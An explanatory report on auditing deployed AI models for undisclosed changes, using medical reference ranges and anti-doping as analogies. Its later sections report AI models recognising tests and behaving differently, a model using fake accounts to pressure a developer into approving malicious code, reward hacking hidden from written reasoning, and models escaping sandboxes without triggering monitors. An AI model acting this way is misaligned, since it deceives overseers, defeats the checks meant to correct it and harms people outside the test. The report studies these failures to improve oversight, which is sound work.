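Some laboratories test another 20 people if three or four of the first group fall outside the interval, a procedure that *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* describes. Testing the second group cuts the chance of rejecting a sound interval to about 1%, but raises the chance of accepting the bad one to about 58%.

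The rule also doesn't account for how far outside the interval a result lies. *Establishment and verification of reference intervals for blood cell analysis* used it to check intervals for people living at very high altitude. The interval for red cell distribution width passed even though one of the 20 people had a value of 22.8%, above the upper limit of 18.8%.

An AI auditor can easily run a better test. Suppose a range contains 95% of the old version's reply lengths. The auditor could collect 100 replies from the new version to comparable prompts and accept the range if no more than nine fall outside it. This test would reject the range about 3% of the time if it still contained 95% of reply lengths, and accept it about 6% of the time if 15% fell outside. The auditor can also easily compare the two versions on the same questions while both are available, but a provider can withdraw the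 old one.

### Updates that providers do not disclose

In both medical cases, somebody knows when the change began and roughly what it should do, but an AI auditor often knows neither. Updates are also frequent. DeepSeek moved the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A new model may change refusals, tone, accuracy and reply length all at once, leaving few old ranges that are safe to keep.

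Abraham and Bucknall measured how much providers disclose about changes after release. They asked 29 questions, such as whether customers can select a fixed version and whether the provider publishes a log of changes. They answered the questions using public documents and ordinary API access.

| Provider | Points | Share of applicable maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62% |
| Cohere | 22 | 63% |
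| Anthropic | 20 | 54% |
| Google | 18 | 49% |
| xAI | 15 | 41% |
| Mistral | 15 | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 41% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34% |
| Meta | 8 | 22% |

One researcher did the scoring, and the other checked the evidence. Restricted access to Meta's API may have lowered Meta's score. The scores measure only disclosure, so a low score is not evidence that a company changes its models more often.

None of the nine developers gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in its published safety tests. Seven publish numerical safety results, but six of them do not name a fixed version that customers can also use. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while programmers select dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not identify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic does name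 such a version, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions.

Even when a provider names the version, customers have to trust that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones it tested. Replicate, which hosts models, partly solves this by labeling each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from its contents. Customers can use the hash to check later whether the contents have changed.

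A baseline may not transfer between hosts either. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and most of the hosts in the study do not disclose the numerical precision at which they run a model.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for action after a change.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
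| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools or computing budget | Record and disclose the change by a deadline |

The first two triggers need numerical limits, which Abraham and Bucknall leave to regulators. The component trigger is the most useful of the three because it needs no limit and applies even when every test result looks normal. However, a provider can disclose only the changes it knows it has made.

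### Two episodes at Anthropic

Anthropic has twice accidentally made its models' answers worse, and both times users noticed before the company had found the causes. The first episode was the 2025 fault that Chishti and colleagues cite as an example of a silent change. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces it to three bugs.

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could accept much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common, and it peaked at 16% of requests on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the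 wrong server.

The other two bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other affected a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes dropped the best one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this problem until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time.

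Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that bypassed the normal routing would not have detected the routing error at all, and an average score would have diluted its effect. If misrouted requests failed 10 percentage points more often than others, the overall failure rate would have risen by only 0.08 points at first and 1.6 points at the peak.

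Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers. The three bugs produced different symptoms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. In its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs, and promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the live service. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation.

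The second episode affected Claude Code and two related products in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes.

| Change | Dates in effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable answers |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
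| A system prompt that limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one test |

These changes got past Anthropic's checks in different ways. Its tests correctly showed that medium effort made the model slightly less capable, but the company wrongly thought users would prefer the extra speed. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests because it affected only sessions that users resumed after leaving them idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. The new system prompt passed several weeks of testing, and engineers found the 3% drop only when they ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did.

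Anthropic says users made the repairs possible, especially those who posted examples that engineers could reproduce. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that her analysis showed Claude reading less before it edited code and reasoning less deeply. Both findings fit the causes that Anthropic later identified. However, her data came from real work rather than fixed questions, so a change in the tasks could also have affected the findings.

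Complaints are less useful when nobody is watching the model work. Another user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they are working with the model, but in an automated process it may go undetected until several tasks later.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public, and will gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

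The episode also shows the danger of setting a new baseline at the wrong time. An auditor who set one on 1 April, when the lower reasoning effort and the bug were both in effect, would have recorded both problems as normal, and the repairs on 7 and 10 April might then have looked like drift. An auditor who tested only the API would have missed the whole episode, because neither the API nor the model's weights had changed.

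### Detecting a changed model from outside

Outsiders can look for changes with a regression set, a fixed collection of tasks that the system should still be able to do after an update. Chishti and colleagues sort the tasks by risk and set a separate pass mark for each group. For a programming assistant, they suggest that at least 95% of database code should pass its tests, all structured data should have the right format, and no code should violate the security rules.

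Chishti and colleagues tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable from one model to the next, while tasks that required data in a strict format failed more often. An overall score could have hidden this pattern. The trial was small, and they acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and do not know how many repetitions are enough.

The number of repetitions matters most when the pass mark is 100%. A model that formats 99% of its answers correctly has a 67% chance of getting 40 out of 40 right, but only a 2% chance of getting 400 out of 400. The operator could therefore improve the model's chance of passing by testing it less. A better rule would set a tolerable failure rate and require enough answers to show that the model fails less often than that.

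A regression set detects only the kinds of failure its designers thought of. Comparing the outputs statistically can detect other changes. In a permutation test, the auditor collects answers to the same prompts before and after a suspected update and calculates how much the two sets differ. The auditor then pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the difference, repeating the split and the calculation thousands of times. If the random splits rarely produce a difference as large as the original one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

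Short answers keep the cost down. If an update raises the rate at which a model answers "yes" to a borderline question from 50% to 60%, the auditor would need about 390 one-word answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some APIs also report the probability of each candidate token, which can show a shift with fewer repeated queries. But such a sensitive test may also pick up harmless differences between servers.

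*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) budgets about $100 for 16,200 requests in a planned experiment on a fixed model version. At that rate, the 780 one-word answers would cost about $5.

Liu's own results show how hard it is to explain a difference that a test has found. An AI agent learned which style of answer a judge preferred on one kind of task, and a coefficient measured how strongly this affected what the agent learned on another kind. With one GPT-4o snapshot as the judge, the coefficient averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight runs, although the snapshot had the same name. A permutation test of the difference gave p < 0.0001.

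Liu concluded that OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it. But Liu had used a reseller for both sets of runs. When the experiment ran through another service on 27 June, the coefficient was back at 0.99. A lasting update to the snapshot should have affected that run too. A temporary fault at the reseller or in the testing software would explain the results at least as well.

Providers' terms of service can also discourage outside tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader bans on using the service to compete. Cohere, which had the highest percentage in their study, explicitly forbids benchmarking. The two propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing.

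### Small losses that add up

Suppose an operator accepts any update that scores no more than 3 percentage points below the previous version. Five updates that each lose 2 points will all pass, and the system will end up 10 points worse. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when they test each new drug against the last one approved and accept it if it is only slightly less effective.

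Feng and colleagues simulated updates to medical AI systems and found that sensitivity and specificity both declined substantially under a rule that compared each update only with the last approved version. They allowed a loss of up to 5 points on either measure if the other improved. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points.

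Comparing every update with the original version prevents this decline but doesn't stop a system from losing later gains. In a second simulation, the proposed systems improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The fixed comparison performed about as badly as approving every update, because a system that had improved a lot could lose most of its gains and still be better than the original.

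Even used together, the two comparisons can miss a slow decline that follows an improvement. The table applies each rule to three series of scores, with a tolerance of 3 points.

| Scores, starting with the original | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original | Compared with both | Compared with every accepted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 80 | No alarm | Alarm at 86 | Alarm at 86 | Alarm at 86 |
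| 90, 94, 97, 91 | Alarm at 91 | No alarm | Alarm at 91 | Alarm at 91 |
| 90, 96, 94, 92, 90, 88 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm at 92 |

Feng and colleagues recommend the rule in the last column, which controlled bio-creep in their simulations. For a single score, it means comparing each update with the best version so far. But the highest of several past scores is probably high partly by luck, so a new version that is just as good will tend to look worse. The operator can avoid this by testing both versions on fresh questions. If the provider has withdrawn the earlier version, the operator has only its saved answers and should allow for the error in its score.

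Repeated decisions also create more chances to make a mistake, just as extra blood tests make a false alarm more likely. Feng and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of bad approvals over a recent period, for example to 0.2 over 15 steps. Each test uses part of this allowance until the test drops out of the period. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this guarantee holds only if the data come from the same source throughout. A fixed set of questions can meet this condition, but live conversations may not, because they change as users do.

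An update can also pass because the test is too small to detect the loss. To show that a new version is not 3 points worse, the operator needs a confidence interval that excludes a 3-point loss. A finding of no significant difference is not enough. If both versions have a true score of 90%, testing each on about 1,200 independent questions gives an 80% chance of excluding that loss. At Liu's price, the 2,400 answers would cost about $15.

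### Telling an improvement from drift

Even a good update will change some readings, and an operator has to decide which changes to accept. Feng and colleagues define an acceptable update as one that improves at least one measure and does not make any other worse by more than a set margin. If m is a system's score on measure k and ε is the margin, the new version has to satisfy

$$m_k(\text{new}) \ge m_k(\text{old}) - \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

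and have a higher score on at least one measure. The margins can differ. An operator might allow a 3-point loss on style but only 0.1 points on leaks of private data.

This definition assumes that higher is always better, which is true of accuracy but not of reply length or how often a model asks questions. For those measures, the operator should write down the expected changes before seeing the results. If a provider says a new version gives shorter answers, the operator could predict a 20–40% fall in length and no change in refusals. A 30% fall would then be a reason to set a new range for length. If refusals doubled as well, the operator should investigate before replacing that baseline.

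Pregnancy ranges work similarly. Doctors expect haemoglobin to fall, so they use a new range for it, but they have no reason to expect much smaller red cells. They can predict these effects because they have seen many earlier pregnancies. AI auditors have no such record of similar updates, and a provider's description of an update may be vague or missing, so their predictions will be less reliable.

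A change can also cause harm even when it is expected. Anthropic expected medium effort to make Claude Code slightly less capable, and users still objected. The same update can help one customer and cause problems for another, as GPT-4's formatting marks probably did in 2023. Each operator therefore needs its own limits, based on what its system has to do.

An operator that sets a new baseline should keep the old readings, questions and answers. The latest baseline is best for detecting a sudden change, and the older ones show whether small changes have added up. Limits from a written specification should stay the same through an update unless the operator has a separate reason to change them.

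### Legal duties after a change

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment if an update to a high-risk system counts as a "substantial modification". The assessment is the procedure that shows the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

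The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful ones, classified under the Act as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Abraham and Bucknall criticise European rules for not specifying clearly which changes after release require a new evaluation. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to further training. A new system prompt requires no training, so a change like the one that reduced Claude Code's quality would not reach the threshold.

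US rules for medical devices are more specific about planned updates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" algorithms and review later changes separately. In 2019 it proposed that manufacturers describe in advance the changes they expected to make and how they would keep the device safe. Feng and colleagues noted that the proposal did not specify how to decide whether an update was acceptable.

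Congress gave this approach a legal basis in 2022, under the name predetermined change control plan. The plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device, describes the intended changes, how each will be tested, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

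Most chatbots are not medical devices, so these rules do not apply to them. An operator could still write a similar plan listing the expected changes, tests and limits for each update. The operator would also need a procedure for unplanned changes, such as the routing error of August 2025.

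## Systems that respond to being measured

Bone marrow does not respond to the reference range printed on a laboratory report, but the people who read the report can. Doctors can prescribe a drug that raises haemoglobin, and athletes can take it to win races. In both cases, the haemoglobin level may no longer reflect what it used to. AI systems are more exposed to this problem because developers can train a model on the measure an auditor uses, and a model can sometimes recognise when it is being tested.

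### Drugs that raise haemoglobin

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin (EPO), the hormone that stimulates the marrow to produce red cells, so many people with chronic kidney disease become anaemic. Manufactured EPO has been available since the 1980s. *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Teehan and Benz, 2011) recounts that it replaced many transfusions and that patients in early studies had more energy. Anaemic patients were also more likely to develop heart failure, so raising their haemoglobin to normal seemed likely to protect them. Doctors used manufactured EPO widely before any large trial had established the best haemoglobin level to aim for.

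The CHOIR trial, published in 2006 as *Correction of anemia with epoetin alfa in chronic kidney disease*, randomly assigned 1,432 patients to a haemoglobin target of 135 or 113 g/L. Investigators designed it to detect a 25% reduction in deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for heart failure in the higher-target group. That group had more of these events, 125 against 97 (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74), and the organisers stopped the trial early. Quality of life improved by similar amounts in both groups.

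TREAT, a larger trial, enrolled 4,038 people with diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. Half received darbepoetin, a related drug, with a target haemoglobin of about 130 g/L. The others received a placebo, and darbepoetin only if their haemoglobin fell below 90 g/L. Three months into the trial, median haemoglobin was 125 g/L in the first group and 106 g/L in the second.

| Outcome in TREAT | Darbepoetin | Placebo |
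|---|---|---|
| Death or a cardiovascular event | 31.4% | 29.7% |
| Stroke | 5% | 2.6% |
| Transfusion | 14.8% | 24.5% |

The drug raised the reading and prevented a transfusion in about one patient in ten. It also led to roughly one additional stroke for every 42 patients. The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues concluded in *A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes* (2009) that for many people the risk would outweigh the benefits.

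*Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression* notes that some researchers doubted CHOIR because the higher-target group had more high blood pressure and worse heart failure at the start. In TREAT the imbalance favoured the drug, since more of the placebo group had a history of cardiovascular disease, so it cannot explain the strokes. The cause of the harm is still uncertain. A 2021 review, *Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease*, lists the higher doses as one possible cause, and in CHOIR many patients in the higher-target group never reached their target despite larger doses. A haemoglobin of 135 g/L may therefore be harmless in itself. The trials tested a policy of using these drugs to push patients towards that level, and the policy did not produce the better health usually seen in patients with that haemoglobin.

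UK guidelines lowered the haemoglobin target to 100–120 g/L after the trials. The later *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* applies the target only to patients who take these drugs, not to those whose haemoglobin rises on iron alone. It also recommends that clinics audit the average drug dose alongside the share of patients in range, because the same reading can mean different things depending on how a patient reached it.

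### The Athlete Biological Passport

Endurance athletes have misused EPO to raise their haemoglobin and so carry more oxygen to their muscles. In 1997 the International Cycling Union began to bar male riders from racing if their haematocrit exceeded 50%. A rider with a natural level of 42% could dope substantially without reaching that limit, while a healthy rider at 51% would fail. Dopers could also use the limit as a target.

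The Union introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2008, and the World Anti-Doping Agency adopted common rules for it in 2009. Testers use the passport to look for the effects of doping on the blood, because a direct test can detect the drug for only a limited time. Its software first sets an athlete's expected range from the values of comparable athletes, then adjusts it as the athlete's own results come in, much as personal reference intervals are adjusted for patients.

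One of its main measures combines haemoglobin with reticulocytes, which are young red cells:

$$\text{OFF-score} = \text{haemoglobin (g/L)} - 60\sqrt{\text{reticulocytes (\%)}}$$

A man with a haemoglobin of 150 g/L and 1% reticulocytes (new red cells) scores 90. When an athlete stops taking EPO, the marrow makes few new red cells for a while because the blood already has plenty. He might then have a haemoglobin of 165 g/L with 0.36% reticulocytes, which scores 129. A high haemoglobin has many possible causes, but few of them also suppress the production of new red cells.

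The software raises an alert when a value falls outside the range that should contain 99% of a clean athlete's results. If 1,000 clean athletes each gave six samples, one measure would produce about 60 false alerts. An expert therefore reviews the profile without knowing whose it is, and considers explanations other than doping, such as altitude, illness or a badly stored sample. Three experts have to agree before the authorities treat the profile as evidence of doping.

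Extreme reticulocyte values became much rarer in professional cycling around the time the passport arrived. Fewer riders may have been doping, or those who doped may have been keeping the effects small, and we can't tell which from the blood values alone. In a 2011 experiment by Michael Ashenden and colleagues, ten volunteers took EPO for up to 12 weeks. The total amount of haemoglobin in their bodies rose by about 10%, yet the passport software flagged none of them while they were taking the drug. The passport tracks the concentration of haemoglobin in a sample, which isn't enough to calculate the body's total.

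A personal range therefore limits how much an athlete can dope without being detected, but it cannot rule doping out. Anti-doping authorities also use unusual profiles to choose whom to test directly for drugs, which makes it harder for an athlete to pass by managing one set of numbers.

The reading became less informative in both the athletes' tests and the kidney trials, though only the athletes were trying to deceive anyone. An auditor who finds the same problem in an AI system should therefore not assume that a person or the model intended it.

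### Training or selecting on the measure

A developer can distort a measure just by choosing among versions of a model. Suppose a developer scores 20 equally good versions on a test with a standard error of 2 points and releases the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 3.7 points too high. An auditor who later repeats the test with fresh questions will probably get a lower score, which could look like drift even though the model hasn't changed.

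Some developers have had many versions of a model to choose from. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The researchers also trained a model on different amounts of data from the ranking. Without this data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on a test built from similar conversations. When the data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%, but its score on a test of general knowledge did not improve.

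Training on a measure can still be right. If a panel shows that a chatbot leaks private data and the developer trains it to stop, the better score reflects a real repair, as when iron tablets raise haemoglobin in someone who lacks iron. Problems arise when the model can improve its score without a real repair, as GPT-4o did in 2025 when its flattery won users' approval.

Auditors therefore need to know which measures a developer used to train a model or choose a version, just as kidney clinics record the drug dose. If the developer will not disclose this, auditors should be more suspicious of a large gain on a well-known public test than of a similar gain on an obscure one.

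### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

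The 96% figure counts the runs in which the model considered the possibility. In some of them it may have decided that the situation was real, and the figure does not show whether its behaviour changed. A rate for ordinary use would also make the figure more informative. itbb's *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* gives such a comparison for other models, which showed unspoken signs of suspecting a test in 16% of safety tests and under 1% of normal use. Those signs are a different measure from Mythos's written reasoning, so the figures cannot be combined.

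Evaluation awareness matters for drift because it can change between versions. Let f be the share of ordinary conversations in which a model fails, g the share of tests it fails when it recognises them, and r the share of tests it recognises. If it treats the other tests like ordinary conversations, then

$$\text{measured failure rate} = (1-r)f + rg$$

Suppose a model fails in 2% of ordinary conversations, never fails a test it recognises, and recognises half of them. The auditor measures a failure rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, although users experience as many failures as before. If the next version instead still recognises half the tests but fails in 4% of ordinary conversations, the measured rate doubles to 2%. Drift therefore stays visible when the level of recognition is constant, though it looks smaller in percentage points,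 but a change in recognition can hide drift or look like an improvement.

During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI tested them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on whether improved training or awareness of the test was responsible. The improved scores cannot settle the question, because either cause would produce them.

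Readings of models' internal activity offer some evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. For each transcript in Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs of test awareness, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings linked the awareness to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The choice could be as minor as how carefully the model worded a reply.

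Recognising a test does not always lead to better behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A belief that nobody was real cannot easily explain those attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

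These experiments were also simulations, so the model may have suspected a test even when it gave the answer about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model has reasoned that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour calls for more caution, because if a model refuses to attack after concluding that it is in a test, the auditor learns little about what it would do elsewhere.

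### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors read it for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning.

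Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the company's safety report. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

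If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. An auditor who counted only the hacking terms would have recorded a large improvement.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the graders could no longer see the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model stopped mentioning hacking in the other run. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since a model may find more shortcuts as training continues even if its reasoning is not penalised. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

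Like Google, Anthropic has put this kind of pressure on written reasoning. Its August 2026 risk report discusses training that exposed reasoning to grading, according to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

In the Google case, training penalized certain words, and the model produced fewer of them in general. This differs from test recognition because the model did not have to identify a test. A gap between what a model displays and what has changed inside it can also arise without a penalty. In Kaplan's experiments, reasoning hid much of the drift in a model's weights, and he did not attribute this to any concealed intent.

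Written reasoning can also become less informative because a model needs less of it. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take up to about six minutes. A fall in the number of suspicious remarks could therefore mean that the model is taking fewer shortcuts, that it has been penalized for mentioning them, or that it is doing more of the work without writing it down. To tell which, an auditor has to check the solutions as well as the written reasoning.

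### What the remedies leave uncovered

The simplest protection against training on the measure is for an auditor to keep some of the panel's questions, or preferably an entire measure, secret from everyone who trains the model or chooses between versions. If the public score rises by 8 points and the secret score by 1, most of the gain is probably specific to the public questions.

Secret test questions become less reliable with use. An outsider who sends them through a provider's API reveals them to the provider, and a developer who uses the results to choose a version is selecting for performance on those questions. Keeping questions secret also does not prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a question as a test without having seen it before.

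Samples of real use avoid much of that problem because the conversations are not tests. OpenAI monitors its models during internal use as well as running fixed tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). But real conversations seldom contain the situations that matter most. If an opportunity for serious harm arises in one conversation in a million, an operator who samples 5,000 a day will see such a conversation about every 200 days.

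Monitoring can affect the sample. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. Monitors that check only an agent's actions have also become less reliable. AISI asked models to try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can do. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

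The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. The result shows what the model could do when instructed, but is little evidence of how often it would try to escape in ordinary use.

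Auditors can also make test questions resemble ordinary requests, for example by replaying tasks that users have submitted, with their permission. The tests need realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a request is a test. Auditors can check the tests by having a separate model sort an equal mixture of tests and real requests. If that model is right only about half the time, there is no obvious difference between the two, although the model under test may still detect one that the separate model missed.

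This works well for measures such as reply length, flattery and the accuracy of routine code. It works less well for dangerous behaviour, because a scenario that offers a chance to do serious harm is unusual however carefully the auditor writes it. More realistic test environments can also be dangerous. The July evaluation reached a real developer who had no part in it. Tests of harmful actions therefore need to be isolated from the outside world, which may make them easier for the system to recognise.

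Internal readings could measure the effect that cheema found missing from Anthropic's account. A researcher would find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to recognising a test, weaken it, and run the same scenarios with and without the change. If weakening it raised failures from 1% to 4%, recognition had probably been improving the test results. The researcher would also have to alter an unrelated direction by the same amount for comparison, because any change to the activations can affect the model's behaviour.

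These readings also have weaknesses. Kaplan's reading for power-seeking shifted even after harmless training. If developers train models to produce good readings, the readings may become as misleading as the reasoning in Google's penalised run, so they are most useful as a check when developers keep them out of training.

Testers' access limits which remedies they can use. An outsider with an ordinary API account can use secret questions and realistic requests, but only the provider can give access to real conversations and the internal activity of closed models, and the provider benefits from good results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers should have the same access as a company's employees, partly because some failures arise long before a final version exists. Testers with that access could find out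 which measures the developer had trained on and run the activation experiment themselves.
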